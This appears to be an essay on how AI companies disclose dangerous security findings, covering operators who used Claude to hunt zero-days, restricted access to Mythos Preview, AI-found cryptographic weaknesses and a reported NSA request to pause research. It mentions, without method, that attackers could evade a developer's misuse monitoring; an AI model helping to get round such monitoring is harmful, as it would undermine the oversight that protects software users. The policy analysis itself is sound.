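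An AI company may also need to disclose flaws in other companies' software. In one case, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had Claude search the software of network appliances for flaws around the clock. One of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. When Anthropic investigates such a group, it may learn of flaws that attackers already have and the appliances' makers don't know about. Anthropic should give the makers those details immediately. Its account of the case mentions banned accounts and extra monitoring, but not whether the company contacted the makers.

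Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and points to their safeguards. This finding reflects well on its most expensive products, and again only Anthropic has the logs. An attacker who evaded its monitoring would not appear in the count.

Anthropic also stood to gain from the 2025 announcement. It argued that the abilities attackers had used also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense" and advised security teams to try AI in their own work, which could help sell Claude. But publishing meant admitting that spies had used Claude successfully, and without Anthropic's account, the public probably wouldn't have known how much of the campaign was done with Claude. I think the critics were right about the missing details but wrong to treat the report as worthless.

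### Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, citing the model's skill at writing exploits. It also gave those organisations up to $100 million in credits.

Anthropic told the public that the capability existed but let only its chosen partners use it. This helped those defenders more than a briefing would have, because they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had an equally good model.

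Few outsiders could check Anthropic's claims at first. The AI Security Institute's results on simulated networks, from the same month, are good independent evidence, but the academic papers ExploitBench and ExploitGym had to rely on Anthropic to run the model. Flaws the model finds in real software are easier to confirm, but only after the maintainer has fixed them and the details are public.

The head start was useful only while attackers had nothing comparable. Another developer's model matched Mythos Preview on the institute's 32-step attack within weeks, but rival developers can restrict their models too, so open-weight models are the more important comparison. The institute estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, which would put an equivalent between August and November 2026. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median expert thought that a four-month head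 start would reduce the risk from worms. By that standard, Glasswing's partners had about enough time, if they could repair what they found.

The case for letting Anthropic choose the partners is that the alternatives at the time were poor. A general release would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders, while keeping it entirely private would have left defenders without it as other developers caught up. Companies that maintain widely used software can also protect millions of people who never use the model, so it makes sense to start with them.

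But a private company that nobody had appointed made a decision that affected the security of people who were not its customers. Organisations that Anthropic left out had no independent body to appeal to. A security firm with access could improve its products while its competitors waited. Smaller organisations, and those in countries with few large technology companies, were less likely to have a partner looking after their software.

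Giving away model credits also served Anthropic's commercial interest. Partners who build their security work around a free model may pay for it once the credits run out, and credits cost the company less than their list price. Anthropic may still have chosen the right partners, but because of this interest it should have published its criteria, reserved places for volunteer maintainers and let someone independent review refusals.

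Letting a government choose would not necessarily have been fairer. When the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June, defenders in allied countries lost them overnight.

Anthropic has since moved Glasswing's participants into its Specialized Access tier, which other organisations can apply to join. That makes the rules more visible than they were in April, though Anthropic still decides who gets in.

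### Cryptographic attacks that Anthropic and Google published

Mythos Preview could also find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improves on earlier attacks against a version of AES that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the real one. AES is the most widely used cipher that encrypts and decrypts data with the same key.

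Anthropic could publish both the HAWK attack and the AES result because neither affected any system in use. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the two are not equally easy to verify. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can check that it recovers keys and forges signatures. The AES result is a speedup, which is harder to check. A computer-checkable proof may help, but experts still have to make sure that the theorem states what its authors think it does.

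In November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. RSA is a widely used method for encryption and signatures, and newer systems use keys longer than 1024 bits. Google named the method and the key length, so owners of old systems could tell exactly what to replace. It was easier to be open about these weaknesses than it would be for a cipher that most of the internet depends on, because a well-tested replacement was already in wide use.

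### The findings that OpenAI and Anthropic withheld

The next discoveries did affect systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the American government's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

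The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that they told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that the private discussions had been going on since the summer. In his account, the companies believed they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so.

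The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the agency's reason: "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Neither company has named those systems or the models that found the weaknesses. Both are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

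This resembles a software flaw for which a patch exists but may take years to install, so there are good reasons both to warn people early and to withhold the method. Whether to withhold the name of the affected system is harder to judge, because the name would help organisations decide what to replace first but would also show every other group with a strong model where to look.

OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Other organisations can't tell how much longer those two companies have had to prepare, because the dates are secret. A fair arrangement would set a date by which the companies and the government will publish more or explain why they can't. The middle of 2027 would be a natural choice, because the companies expect their systems to be safe by then.

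### A confusing week

The warnings came out in an order that was likely to confuse people. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum schemes. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA called for the replacement of current encryption, with the support of eight technology companies. The same day, in a separate statement, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

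The Monday papers and the secret findings were unrelated, but the two companies did not jointly say so until Saturday. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts had struggled to work out how serious the threat was. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and shares in security companies rose sharply.

A single statement on the first day could have prevented much of this by listing the systems that were not affected and the steps people should take. The market reaction also meant that anyone who knew about the warning in advance could have profited by selling bitcoin. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but a company with a finding like this should forbid everyone who knows about it from trading on it. Researchers who study software flaws rarely have to consider this duty.

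Outsiders can't verify the findings. The NSA's public warning is some evidence that they are real, since the agency has the expertise to check them and had little reason to alarm people for the companies' benefit. But the warning doesn't show how serious they are. The companies could show the work to a few cryptographers with no ties to them or the NSA, and let those cryptographers say publicly whether "not an immediate threat" is a fair description.

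The findings make the companies look both powerful and responsible, which is what they want. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) had already described them as trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing and governments that their models were safe. But the findings also have downsides, including faster migration and closer government control, so treating the announcement as advertising would be too cynical.

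### The reported request to pause

Several news organisations have reported that the NSA asked the companies to stop this research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times story of 3 December, which said the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA. A Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused their work. Google's had nearly stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

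The official statements don't confirm this. In their joint statement, the companies neither announce nor deny a pause. They say they have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. VandeHei reports that the government asked for a pause but that it's unclear whether every company complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the agency disputed the accounts of a request. The accounts agree that the companies and the agency had been discussing limits, but the public evidence for an actual pause still comes from unnamed people.

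The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft, since no one can steal a method that hasn't been developed. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would take the companies' work and use it to break encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and who sees it.

Security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. The comparison is rough, because a general lead in AI may not be a lead in code-breaking, but it suggests that a long pause would become pointless.

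The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award in 2012, makes a more careful case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports close coordination with security agencies and accepts that people may need time to repair deployed systems before the details become public. But she distinguishes caution about disclosing a discovery from slowing down discovery. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and no one can assume that a mathematical idea will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

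Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and Fortune disclosed this above her article. She would benefit from more investment in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on anyone trusting her. The companies quoted her in arguing against slowing research, a position that also serves their interests.

I find her distinction persuasive, with one reservation. If ideas can't be contained, restricting disclosure also only delays their spread, and each new attack gives thieves something else to look for in a company's files. The argument therefore works best when the companies keep looking for weaknesses under tight security and the world is actually replacing its encryption.

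The new safeguards will also affect researchers outside the companies. The joint statement calls repeated attempts to break a system "best practice in cryptography", yet the companies are making it harder for customers to use their models for such attempts. If academic cryptographers have no approved access to the models, much of the search for weaknesses will move inside a few companies. A trusted access tier for cryptographers would reduce that problem.

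The NSA's role is also awkward, because its job includes breaking other countries' codes and it may have uses for a weakness that nobody else knows about. Reuters reports that the agency is considering a rule that would give it the first look at significant code-breaking results. In December it urged everyone to move to stronger encryption, which would make these weaknesses less useful to it. But under a secret first-look rule, outsiders would never learn when it chose to keep a weakness for its own use. Companies should send such findings at the same time to a body without a spying mission, as they reportedly did with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

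### Which duties are voluntary

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe it as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord is one of several arrangements that influence what AI companies disclose, and few of them clearly have legal force.

| Duty | Status in early December 2026 |
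|---|---|
| Get a licence before giving certain models to foreigners | Legally binding when the Commerce Department imposed it on Anthropic in June |
| Publish threat reports | Anthropic describes this as a responsibility and cites no legal duty |
| Report cryptographic weaknesses to the government | The companies did so and cite no legal duty |
| Pause cryptography research | A reported request, which the NSA disputes |
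| Give the NSA a first look, and hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work | Proposals; Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal rules |
| Hire outside safety auditors by 31 December | Agreed between the companies and the White House |

A request from the government is not very different from an order. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Anthropic had also seen in June how quickly the government could restrict its models, so it had good reason to take a request in the autumn seriously. Companies could at least challenge a published rule, and researchers would know what it covers.

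The auditors could help outsiders more than the other arrangements if they get the right access. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have also set dates in January for standards on controlling their models and for reviews by their boards. An auditor with access to the logs could check how Anthropic calculated that AI did 80–90% of a spying campaign, or whether attackers have stayed away from its strongest models. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, so the contracts should let the auditors publish their conclusions without company approval.
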